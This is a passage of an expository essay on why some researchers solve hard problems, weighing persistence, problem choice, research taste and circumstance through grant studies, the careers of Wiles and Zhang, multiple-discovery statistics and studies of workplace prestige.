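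Wang and colleagues compared papers only by scientists who had persisted, whether or not their proposals had been rejected. The study therefore shows how rejection affected people who carried on, but it can't show how those who left would have done if they had stayed. It does suggest that a junior scientist shouldn't treat one narrow rejection as evidence that she lacks ability. It is less clear whether this applies to proposals rejected by a wide margin, because those that just miss the cut-off are already good.

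### When repeated failure leads to improvement

In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to people who fail many times in a row. They used records of 776,721 R01 grant applications by 139,091 scientists, 58,111 start-ups, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. They counted an application as a success if the NIH funded it, a start-up if it went public or sold for a high price, and an attack if it killed someone.

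The records show more long runs of failure than either chance or steady learning would produce, though among those who eventually succeeded, the last attempt before success was usually better than the first. If success were pure chance, later attempts would be no better than earlier ones, and long runs of failure would be rare. With a 20% chance of success each time, about 11% of people would fail ten times in a row and about 1% would fail twenty times. If people steadily learned from failure, their attempts would improve and long runs would be rarer still.

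Yin and colleagues therefore built a model in which people learn from only some of their past. An attempt has many parts, as a grant proposal has a budget, preliminary data and so on, and each part has a quality score between 0 and 1. Before a new attempt, the person looks back at the last *k* attempts and finds the best version of each part. If that version scores *x*, the person makes a new one with probability

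*p* = (1 − *x*)^α

and otherwise reuses the old one. A new version takes time and gets a random score. Reuse takes no time and keeps the old score. The number α is positive and describes how readily people leave good work alone. When α is large, they rarely redo a part that is already good, and when it is small, they keep tinkering.

The model has a threshold because people can forget good work. Suppose α is 0.4 and someone has written a budget that scores 0.99. The chance of rewriting it at the next attempt is 0.01^0.4, or about 16%. One rewrite does no lasting harm, because the good budget is still among the last few attempts and the person can go back to it. It disappears only after *k* rewrites in a row. A new version scores 0.99 or better only once in a hundred tries, so a lost budget is hard to replace, and what matters is how long the good one lasts:

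| Past attempts considered (*k*) | Average attempts before the good version is forgotten |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 |
| 2 | about 46 |
| 3 | about 300 |
| 4 | about 1,900 |

A person who looks back at two attempts keeps the good budget for about 46 attempts on average, which is less than the hundred or so new versions it takes to write another as good. Someone who looks back at three keeps it for about 300. That is still usually too short to find a better version, which takes about 630 attempts because only about one in six is a rewrite. But good work now lasts longer than it takes to replace, and this advantage grows as the work gets better. Someone who looks back at four will usually find a better version before losing the old one. Yin and colleagues show that the threshold is at *k* = 1/α, which is 2.5 in this example. People below it improve a little and then stagnate, while people above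 it keep improving and need less and less time for each attempt because they reuse more of their work. Once *k* is larger than 1/α + 1, looking back further doesn't speed up the improvement, so in this example considering the last four attempts is as good as remembering all of them.

Two people with almost the same habits can therefore get very different results if one is just below the threshold and the other just above it. People who stagnate in the model do more work than the others, because they keep replacing parts that were already good.

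Yin and colleagues compared people who eventually succeeded with people who had failed and not tried again for at least five years. Both groups were large, and they had failed about the same number of times in a row, so the number of attempts didn't distinguish those who later succeeded from the rest. The two groups' first attempts were also about equally good.

The two groups did differ in how they changed between attempts. Those who later succeeded tried again after shorter and shorter gaps, while the others showed no such trend. This difference was already visible by the second failure. Only the group that later succeeded made second attempts that were better than their first, though for the grant applications this early improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

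The records fit the model, but they don't show that memory of past attempts caused the difference. Yin and colleagues never observed how many past attempts anyone considered. A scientist with a well-staffed laboratory can revise a proposal faster and also has a better chance of getting it funded. People who are losing interest will take longer to reapply and will eventually stop. Yin and colleagues think it less likely that the unsuccessful group had put its effort elsewhere, because the pattern appears among scientists, entrepreneurs and terrorists, but people in all three groups can lose interest. Nobody knows how many of those who stopped would have succeeded on the next try.

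Grant applications also differ from open problems because the NIH gives applicants a score and comments, so they can often tell which parts of a failed proposal to keep. A mathematician whose proof has failed may not know whether any of it is worth saving, and without that knowledge she can't learn from failure in the way the model describes.

### Wiles and Zhang

Andrew Wiles, the English mathematician who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is probably the most famous example of persistence in modern mathematics. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated around 1637, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles came across it when he was ten, but as a young mathematician he put it aside and worked on elliptic curves, which then seemed to have little to do with it. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about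 elliptic curves. Wiles then worked on that conjecture for seven years, almost entirely in secret. He announced a proof in June 1993, but it had a serious gap, which he closed in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

Throughout those eight years Wiles kept the same goal, to prove enough of the conjecture to imply Fermat's theorem, but he changed his method. He first tried Iwasawa theory, and when that stalled he switched to a newer method due to Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. The gap was in the part of the proof that relied on the newer method. While trying to understand why it failed, he realised that the newer method supplied what his earlier approach had lacked. In terms of Yin's model, he went back several attempts and reused a part he had dropped.

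Yitang Zhang's career is an example of persistence. In 2013, in his late fifties, he proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2, but nobody had previously proved the claim for any fixed number. Zhang had finished his doctorate in the United States in 1991, on a different open problem, and could not find a university research post. For several years he took other jobs, including one at a sandwich shop, before becoming a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire.

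Zhang kept the framework of an existing method but changed one of its requirements. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that their approach would work if someone could prove that primes are spread a little more evenly than anyone had managed to show. Specialists had tried to get past this obstacle and failed. Zhang proved a more limited statement, covering only certain sequences of numbers, and showed that it was enough. Wiles, by contrast, kept his goal but changed his main technique.

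Within months Polymath8, an online collaboration of mathematicians, refined Zhang's method and lowered the bound on the gap from 70 million to 4,680. In November 2013 James Maynard lowered it to 600 with a different and simpler method. Maynard was encouraged by knowing that the problem could be solved, but his method did not need Zhang's new result about how primes are spread. He had only recently finished his doctorate, so solving the problem evidently did not require twenty years of obscurity.

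We can't tell from Wiles and Zhang how often persistence works, because of survivorship bias. The bias is especially severe here, since both men worked largely out of sight. If Wiles had failed after seven years of secret work, hardly anyone would have known that he had tried. His story would be the same whether nine others like him had failed or 99 had, but the success rate would be one in ten in the first case and one in a hundred in the second.

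## The case for strategy: choosing the problem

Andrew Wiles began serious work on Fermat's Last Theorem only in 1986, when Ribet's result gave him a way to attack it. Ten years earlier, the same ability and persistence might not have been enough. People who explain success by strategy think his case is typical. They argue that many researchers are clever and work hard, and that those who solve hard problems differ from the others mainly in what they choose to work on.

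### Hamming's lunch table

The best-known version of this argument is a talk from the same year, *You And Your Research*, in which Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make a lasting contribution. He based his answer on the colleagues he had watched during his thirty years as a mathematician at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

Hamming used to eat lunch with the Bell Labs chemists. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and later which of those problems they were working on. He had to find other people to eat with after he finally asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important.

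One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming months later that he had thought about the question all summer. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of Engineering, and Hamming said he never heard of the others again. This is weak evidence, since McCall may already have been the most ambitious person at the table. McCall said he hadn't changed his research, so a better choice of problem can't have set him apart, at least at first.

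Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had "a reasonable attack" on it. In a passage quoted in the forum post *The Hamming Question*, he says that he and his colleagues didn't work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had such an attack, although any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. By this definition, a problem can become important suddenly, and only for some people. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, became important in 1986, mainly for mathematicians who understood elliptic curves.

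The definition is useful only if people can recognise a reasonable attack before it works. Most people who failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem presumably thought their attacks were reasonable. The definition also helps little with a problem that nobody knows how to approach, since somebody has to work on it before an attack exists.

Hamming's practical advice was to be ready. According to a set of notes on the talk, also titled *You and Your Research*, he estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind. When they find an idea that might help with one, they drop everything else and pursue it. His answer to people who put great science down to luck was that luck decides which discovery a scientist makes, but a well-prepared scientist will sooner or later make one.

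As an invented example, suppose each problem has a 3% chance per year of becoming attackable. Someone waiting for one problem has a 26% chance of seeing an opening within ten years, while someone watching 15 independent problems has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. But she must also notice the opening and have the skills to use it. That can be difficult if the problem is far from her earlier work, because new work tends to have less impact the further a researcher moves (the pivot penalty).

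### Scoring a problem before starting

Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, complained that scientists rarely discuss openly how to choose a problem. Students have to work it out for themselves, and may settle for whatever will get them published and employed.

Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, compares problems on two scales: how feasible each one is (roughly, how long it should take) and how much knowledge it would add. If one problem is easier than another and would add more knowledge, the researcher can rule out the other. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, on which a problem that would add more knowledge is always harder. A new doctoral student should usually choose one of the easier problems because she needs a result soon, while an established scientist can take on a harder one. Alon also recommends waiting three months before committing to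 a problem.

Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) reports that Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his late mentor Christopher Walsh developed a framework and a course on choosing research problems. Their 2024 paper, *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*, points out that scientists often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. Fischbach and Walsh weigh a project's chance of success against its impact if it works. They also consider the order of the work. In *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree* (2024), an episode of the podcast Night Science, Fischbach recommended identifying early experiments whose results decide whether to continue.

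The order in which a researcher does the work can determine which of two problems is the better choice. Suppose a biochemist can either work out how a known drug binds to a known enzyme, or find the molecule through which a gut bacterium may cause a disease. The enzyme project takes a year and has a 90% chance of success. The bacterium project would be worth ten times as much, but it succeeds only if the bacterium causes the disease and she finds the molecule. She thinks the bacterium is 40% likely to be the cause, and she can test this in mice in six months. Finding the molecule takes three and a half years and has a 50% chance of success.

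| | Enzyme | Bacterium, molecule first | Bacterium, mice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average time spent | 1 year | 3.75 years | 1.9 years |
| Average value per year | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

If she looks for the molecule first, the bacterium project is clearly worse than the enzyme project. If she starts with the mice, she has a 60% chance of stopping after six months. That cuts the average time to 0.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.9 years and makes the bacterium project slightly better, even though neither her ability nor the problem has changed.

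But the answer depends heavily on guesses. If the bacterium result were worth eight times as much as the enzyme result instead of ten, the enzyme project would again be the better choice, by 0.90 to 0.84. Nobody can value an unmade discovery that precisely. The choice also depends on how much risk she can take, which is Alon's point about careers. A student with four years might test the mice first and fall back on the enzyme if the mice stay healthy. She would still have a 26% chance of finishing with neither result, compared with 10% if she did the enzyme project first.

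Projects also change along the way. *How to develop a research question, Part II* (2014), a blog post about Alon's article, describes researchers who start out looking for one answer, get lost, and end up solving a problem they hadn't known about. Scores given to their original problem would have been of little use. Neither Alon nor Fischbach and Walsh compared researchers who used their methods with similar researchers who didn't, so it is hard to know how much the methods help.

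### What biomedical scientists choose

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans measured the research choices of a whole field using about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, final version 2015).

They represented chemical knowledge as a network in which each point is a chemical and a link joins two chemicals that have appeared in the same paper. A new paper can repeat an existing link, add a new link between two known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the network, which they call a jump. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

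Foster and colleagues then sorted whole papers in the same way and counted their citations over three years:

| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | – |
| New link | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The last column assumes that scientists want as many citations as possible. A project's value is then its chance of getting published multiplied by the citations it would receive. Since 8.38/12.90 is 0.65, a jump is the better choice only if it succeeds at least 65% as often as a repeat. If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, at least 52% of jumps would have to. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that scientists can usually expect more citations from safe work. They couldn't check this directly, because failed projects don't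 produce papers they could count.

Major prizes seem to reward risk more. Foster and colleagues looked at papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. Winners of the most elite prizes, including the Nobel, were more likely than typical scientists to introduce new chemicals and to find new links within a cluster of closely related chemicals. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take as many risks as they do because they hope for such recognition.

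This fits both the strategy and the talent explanations. Perhaps only very able scientists can get risky projects to work, in which case the novelty of their published papers partly reflects their ability. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, are more far-sighted, or are just luckier.

Their measure also works poorly for hard open problems. If a biologist explains how two much-studied molecules cause a disease, the measure counts the work as repeating a link, even if others had failed on the question for decades. Many hard problems involve much-studied subjects like these because people have already tried to solve them.

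### The cost of playing safe

Safe choices may make sense for each scientist but slow the field down. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, tried to measure this slowdown. In their model, molecules form a network, and each experiment tests one possible link between two of them. A molecule's importance depends on how many links it already has, and a problem's difficulty depends on how far apart its two molecules are in the network. The researchers used millions of papers and patents to estimate which experiments scientists prefer. They then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network and counted how many experiments each needed to uncover it.

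Scientists' actual strategy worked well for exploring a new field. In mature fields it was much less efficient than the best alternatives, because scientists kept studying molecules close to a few well-known ones. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), scientists became more cautious as a field aged, while the efficient strategies called for more risk. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery in the simulations, and in practice it would stop laboratories from repeating each other's failures.

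*The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) describes a similar concentration in drug development. In its simulations, a search that followed the network of interactions between human proteins chose 4,055 proteins as drug targets, compared with 1,121 under a model of current practice.

A wider search is better only if the neglected possibilities are worth testing. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists publish only a small percentage of the connections they could make between known facts. It suggests that this may be because scientists lack resources or interest, but also because many of the combinations may lead to negative results.

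Even if Rzhetsky and colleagues are right about the field as a whole, an individual who wants to solve a problem shouldn't necessarily take more risks. If a thousand scientists each try a long shot and ten succeed, science may gain a great deal, but the other 990 have little to show for it. The ten would look like excellent strategists, although they made the same kind of choice as everyone else.

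### What research taste consists of

Experienced researchers rarely calculate expected values and mostly rely on research taste. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. In a 2025 essay on understanding and cultivating research taste, he gave an unusually specific account of it. He uses the term for judgement in any open-ended research decision, from choosing a problem to choosing the next experiment.

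Nanda divides taste into four parts. The first is intuition, such as a quick feeling that an idea is promising or a result looks wrong. The second is a deep understanding of the subject, which helps a researcher explain and check those feelings. The third is an overview of the field, including which questions matter and what other people have tried. The fourth is conviction, which keeps a researcher going through setbacks but can also keep them working on a bad idea. Conviction overlaps with persistence, so someone with taste in Nanda's sense may succeed partly for reasons unrelated to choosing well.

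Nanda thinks people learn taste roughly as a neural network does, from many examples with feedback. Researchers get feedback on small decisions quickly, but it can take months or years to find out whether a project was a good idea. If an experiment takes a day and a project takes a year, a researcher gets a couple of hundred lessons about experiments for every lesson about choosing projects. Taste in problems therefore tends to develop late. Nanda suggests learning from a mentor's experience to speed this up. A student can predict what her mentor will say about a decision, then ask, and find out why any prediction was wrong.

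In a chapter for the OECD, Wieman and Price are similarly optimistic about teaching problem-solving. They identify a set of decisions that shape how people solve problems in science and engineering, and argue that teachers can assess how well students make these decisions.

### Whether taste is just talent

A broad definition of talent includes taste, since choosing a good approach is part of solving a problem. The useful question is whether people who are equally good at solving a given problem differ in how well they choose problems, and whether that difference predicts success. Olympiad results can't answer this, because the organisers choose the problems. A proper test has to record people's judgements before the results are known.

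The largest such test, Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), compared reviewers' scores with research outcomes for more than 130,000 grants funded by the NIH. Better scores were followed by more successful research, even after controlling for applicants' records and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. So reviewers could see something about a project's prospects that the applicant's record didn't show. Some of what they saw may still have been the applicant's ability, since able people tend to write better proposals.

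AI research is convenient for testing taste because experiments are quick and many use the same benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from conference papers and tested whether human experts and language models could pick the one that had performed better. In language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas and could look up earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time on the same task and 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs. OpenAI's o3, without the training, did no better than guessing, even when it could look up papers.

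This result suggests that problem-solving ability can exist without taste, at least in AI models. On most reasoning tasks o3 was stronger than GPT-4.1, but it had no taste by this measure, while GPT-4.1 gained some after training on thousands of examples with feedback. This is roughly what we would expect from Nanda's account. Newer models may do better without special training.

This result is weaker evidence against the human experts' judgment than it seems, because both ideas in each pair came from published work, which left out the obviously bad ones, and the experts may not have known every topic well. In a neuroscience test by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024), experts correctly distinguished real abstracts from versions with altered results about 63% of the time, and AI models did so about 81% of the time. Both tasks are very different from judging whether a problem is worth five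 years of work.

Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either human experts or an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work. Reviewers preferred the AI model's ideas before the experiments, but their ratings of those ideas fell more afterward, which closed the gap. Even expert reviewers can therefore misjudge which ideas are better before anyone has tried them.

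Relying on judgement might even make matters worse. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman found that simulated scientists who chose experiments at random developed more accurate theories than those who tried to confirm or refute their existing theories, because the random choices covered more of the possibilities. But every simulated experiment produced data, whereas most attempts on a hard open problem produce very little. A mathematician who picked conjectures at random would spend nearly all her time on ones she had no way to attack.

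## The case for circumstance: timing, surroundings and support

Whether a mathematician has a way to attack a conjecture often depends on what others have just proved, as it did for Wiles and Yitang Zhang. People who explain success by circumstance think such cases are normal. They argue that a problem gets solved once the necessary ideas and tools exist, and that who is working on it matters much less. They also argue that a place with good colleagues, students and funding lets people do work they could not have done elsewhere.

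### The same discovery made twice

The main evidence about timing is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) also lists Fermat and Descartes, who both found the basic principle of analytic geometry. In 2013 Terence Tao and James Maynard independently found essentially the same method for bounding gaps between primes.

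*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 parallel discoveries. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. For example, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought someone was bound to do so once railways and electric motors existed.

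Researchers often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that these "multiples" suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention. According to the historian Brooke, Merton held that discoveries made by only one person would also have been multiples if the first discoverer had not forestalled the others. Part of his evidence was scientists' anxiety about priority, since people who hurry to publish evidently expect a rival to make the same discovery soon.

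They may be wrong about that, and nobody can observe the discovery a rival would have made. Some of the listed cases of multiple discovery are also doubtful. Ogburn and Thomas named five claimants to the steamboat, but Jouffroy ran one in France in 1783 and Fulton began his service on the Hudson in 1807. The steamboat was not a new idea by then, so Fulton's success is poor evidence that inventors converge independently.

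In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as the same discovery if they independently displaced the same earlier reference, so that later authors cited the new papers instead of the old one. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, as Merton had argued. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, just as two different drugs can replace the same older treatment.

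### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied that chance would produce many of these coincidences even if no discovery were inevitable.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 problems at random and solve it. About 368 problems will have one solver, about 264 will have two or more, and about 368 will have none. About 42% of the solved problems will therefore be multiples, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries are never made.

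The formula behind these numbers is the Poisson distribution. If problems have μ solvers on average, the chance that a given problem has exactly *n* is

P(*n*) = μⁿe^(−μ) / *n*!

The chance that nobody solves it is e^(−μ). For a discovery to be 99% certain, μ would have to be about 4.6. Most multiples would then have four or more discoverers, and pairs would be fairly rare.

In *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), Simonton analysed 579 multiples. An average of 0.8 discoverers fits them well:

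| Number of discoverers | Simonton's cases | Expected if μ = 0.8 | Expected if μ = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 435 | 65 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 | 100 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 | 115 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 4 | 299 |

If μ is 0.8, nobody makes about 45% of the possible discoveries in the period. Chance here determines how many people reach a result, whereas luck in the Q model affects how well each paper does.

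Merton's idea of forestalling weakens Simonton's conclusion, because rivals who hear of a discovery may stop before they repeat it. Suppose that after a first discovery, rivals would repeat it once every four years on average, but they all hear the news within a year and stop. Only 22% of discoveries would become multiples, and nearly all of those would be pairs. Without the news, someone would have repeated 92% of the discoveries within ten years. A list made up mostly of pairs is therefore compatible with discoveries being close to inevitable.

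Li and colleagues also found that some discoveries had many more discoverers than the Poisson model predicts. This would happen if some problems were nearly certain to be solved and others were unlikely to be, because a single average would describe neither kind.

Estimates of how often people repeat each other's work vary widely. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), puts simultaneous discovery in science at around 2–3% and the chance that someone else comes up with a given invention within a decade at perhaps 8%. He also cites a study of patent disputes that implies a rate of about 0.02% a year, roughly 40 times lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but less so for the rest. People already know that solving a famous open problem would be big, so the argument from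 timing is probably stronger for these problems than the average rates suggest.

### How long conjectures stay open

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) examines how long mathematical conjectures stay open. It uses data from the research project AI Impacts, which recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and resolved. The analysis includes unsolved conjectures by counting the years they have been open so far. The results closely fit a curve on which half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years.

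That is equivalent to a constant 0.6% chance of a solution each year. If this rate applied to every conjecture, one that had been open for 200 years would be as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. The chance that anyone in the world would solve a given conjecture would be about 6% over the next ten years and about 21% over a 40-year career. Someone who devoted her career to one conjecture would most likely retire with it still open, however able she was, unless her own work raised the odds substantially.

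Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, got a broadly similar result from 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been resolved. Their best simple fit gave a conjecture a 1% chance of being resolved each year, but they warned that the data were too sparse to rule out quite different patterns. They also estimated a 41% chance that by 2024 someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

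The 41% seems too high even on their own model. A 1% chance each year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question, to 2024. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012. If the yearly chance is constant, the earlier years don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the chance of one between 2012 and 2024 was only about 11%.

A constant rate across the whole list can also hide changes in the chances of individual conjectures. Suppose half of all conjectures have a 3% chance of being solved each year and half have a 0.2% chance. The average starts at 1.6%, but after 50 years most of the easier ones have been solved, and the average for the rest is about 0.75%. For the average to stay level, the chances of the remaining conjectures would have to rise, as they would if mathematicians kept developing better tools. A level rate is therefore evidence that timing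 matters, but only mild evidence because, as Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were eventually solved, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were.

New tools can quickly change the rate at which open problems are solved. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematical problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026. According to the published solutions, AI supplied the key mathematics for 55 of them, 41 of those since July.

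### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argued that accumulated knowledge makes new discoveries harder, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. This works against the advantage that accumulating tools and knowledge should bring. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising. A conference version of the paper explains that specialists can do less on their own, so they depend more on teams.

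On this account, success depends partly on when people were born and whom they work with. Suppose a problem requires three specialities that each take five years to master. One person would need fifteen years of preparation, while three specialists would need five, provided they met and could understand each other. In 1700 the same person might have mastered all the relevant mathematics in a few years. Andrew Wiles, for example, needed Richard Taylor's help to finish his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

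Jones derived six predictions from the theory and found evidence consistent with all of them in data on individual inventors. He also used it to explain why doctorates take longer and academics collaborate more. But a shortage of academic jobs could also lengthen training, and expensive equipment could also make teams larger. New ideas can also reduce how much researchers need to learn, as Maynard's simpler method did for prime gaps.

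The burden of knowledge may make talent more important, because people who learn quickly have a bigger advantage when there is more to learn.

### Whether the workplace makes the researcher

Professors at prestigious universities publish more than others, but this could be because those universities hire more productive researchers. To separate the effect of the university from the effect of hiring, *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,453 computer scientists at all 205 North American departments that award doctorates in the subject.

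Way and colleagues compared 194 pairs of people who had trained at similarly prestigious universities and had similar publication records before their first faculty jobs. Over the next five years, the person in each pair who was hired by the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average. They also compared people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at different ones. Those with the more prestigious training published no more than the others, though they received more citations.

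This suggests that the workplace raises output. Way and colleagues also found that departments selected only weakly on publication record. Researchers hired ten places higher in the prestige ranking had published, on average, only 0.28 more papers in the five years before hiring. Prestigious departments didn't seem to get their advantage by dismissing unproductive people either, since departments at every level of prestige kept similar shares of their new staff.

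But the person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57% of the pairs, so some large gaps must have raised the average. Hiring committees also know things that publication records don't show. Two candidates may have six papers each, but one may have had all the ideas in hers, and her referees will probably mention it. Way and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they would expect such qualities to show up in earlier publications too. Their design can remove only some of the effect of selection.

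Prestigious departments have more people to do the work. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) combined records of 78,802 American professors with survey data on graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The top tenth of institutions by prestige had 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor as the bottom tenth. Individual group members at prestigious institutions published hardly any more than those elsewhere, but there were more of them.

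The study's best test used 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Zhang and colleagues matched them on field, earlier output, group size and other characteristics. Three to four years later, those who had moved to places with more funded researchers had, on average, 0.9 more group members than those who had moved to places with fewer. This test comes closer to isolating the effect of a place because it follows people with known records as their surroundings change. But people choose when to move, and a university may offer a large laboratory to someone whose work is about to become more successful. The test also measured group size, not the number of papers, so the link between larger groups and more papers depends on a correlation.

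Zhang and colleagues conclude that elite researchers publish more largely because they have more students and postdocs working with them, but their data leave a good deal of the difference unexplained. For each step up a ten-step scale of prestige, professors published about 0.06 more papers a year with their research groups and 0.04 more without them. So roughly two-fifths of the increase was in papers that the extra students and postdocs had not co-written.

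More labour probably helps with a problem that requires thousands of experiments, but it may do little for an unproved conjecture. In fields where professors seldom publish with their groups, the number of funded researchers didn't predict how much the professors published.

### Mentors and patient funders

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi used data on nearly 40,000 scientists to compare students of mentors who later won a scientific prize with students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won one. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become scientific stars. The most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors.

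The students trained before their mentor won the prize, so the mentor's later fame can't have attracted them. But good students may recognise an exciting laboratory before a prize committee does. The design also selects mentors for a prize they won after the training, and a brilliant student may have helped them win it. It therefore controls for the effect of fame better than for the selection of students.

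*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects, gives them about five years at a time, and is lenient at the first review. Ordinary NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific goals. The study measured how output changed among Hughes investigators and among NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes, who were weighted so that their earlier record as a group resembled that of the Hughes investigators.

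By one estimate, the Hughes programme increased the number of papers its investigators published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This is weak evidence that they took more risks, because people who publish 39% more papers would probably have more failures anyway.

The comparison can't completely separate the effect of the funding from differences between the scientists. The institute's reviewers look for people on the verge of important work, and past publications may not show that promise. Hughes investigators also get more money, so the institute's patience may not be what helped them, although in Wang and colleagues' grant study, applicants who narrowly missed a grant and stayed in science did well with less money. A funder could settle much of this by choosing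 a group of strong finalists and giving long grants to a random half.

### What it would take to replace Kelvin

Defenders of talent can accept most of the evidence from multiple discovery. This evidence shows that someone else would often have made the same discovery, but that person was usually very able too. For example, Leibniz, who developed calculus independently of Newton in the 1670s, was also an exceptional mathematician.

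Merton himself thought that genius mattered. The essay site Edge quotes him as calling a genius "merely an efficient source" of insight, not a unique one. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. Any one of these would probably have come without Kelvin, but it took 30 other people, several of them great scientists, to match the whole set.

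A similar reply applies to prestigious workplaces, where small differences in ability can lead to large differences in who gets in. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows this with a model of academic hiring. If one university's graduates are on average 0.6 standard deviations better than another's, and departments hire only people at least three standard deviations above the second university's average, the first university will place about six times as large a share of its graduates. Large gaps in placement are therefore poor evidence that hiring is unfair, though the model doesn't show that it is fair.

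Defenders of talent have more trouble explaining the gap between equal Olympiad scorers from rich and poor countries, because the scorers' ability was measured before the gap appeared. Even so, an able person can depend heavily on her surroundings and still be hard to replace.

How much one person matters depends on how many others could solve the same problem. Suppose each capable researcher would solve it after 20 years on average, and all of them work independently. With ten researchers, the average wait for a solution is two years, and losing one adds less than three months. With only two, the average wait is ten years, and losing one doubles it. Yitang Zhang's theorem on prime gaps looks like a problem that many others could have solved, since Maynard soon got further without using Zhang's result. Zhang's success had encouraged Maynard, though.

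## How much is ability and how much is chance

Talent, strategy, persistence and circumstance are hard to rank partly because a researcher may need all of them to get a single result. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, analyzed the case in which each is a separate hurdle. He had collected publication records from Bell Labs and other laboratories and found the usual pattern: most people publish little and a few publish a great deal.

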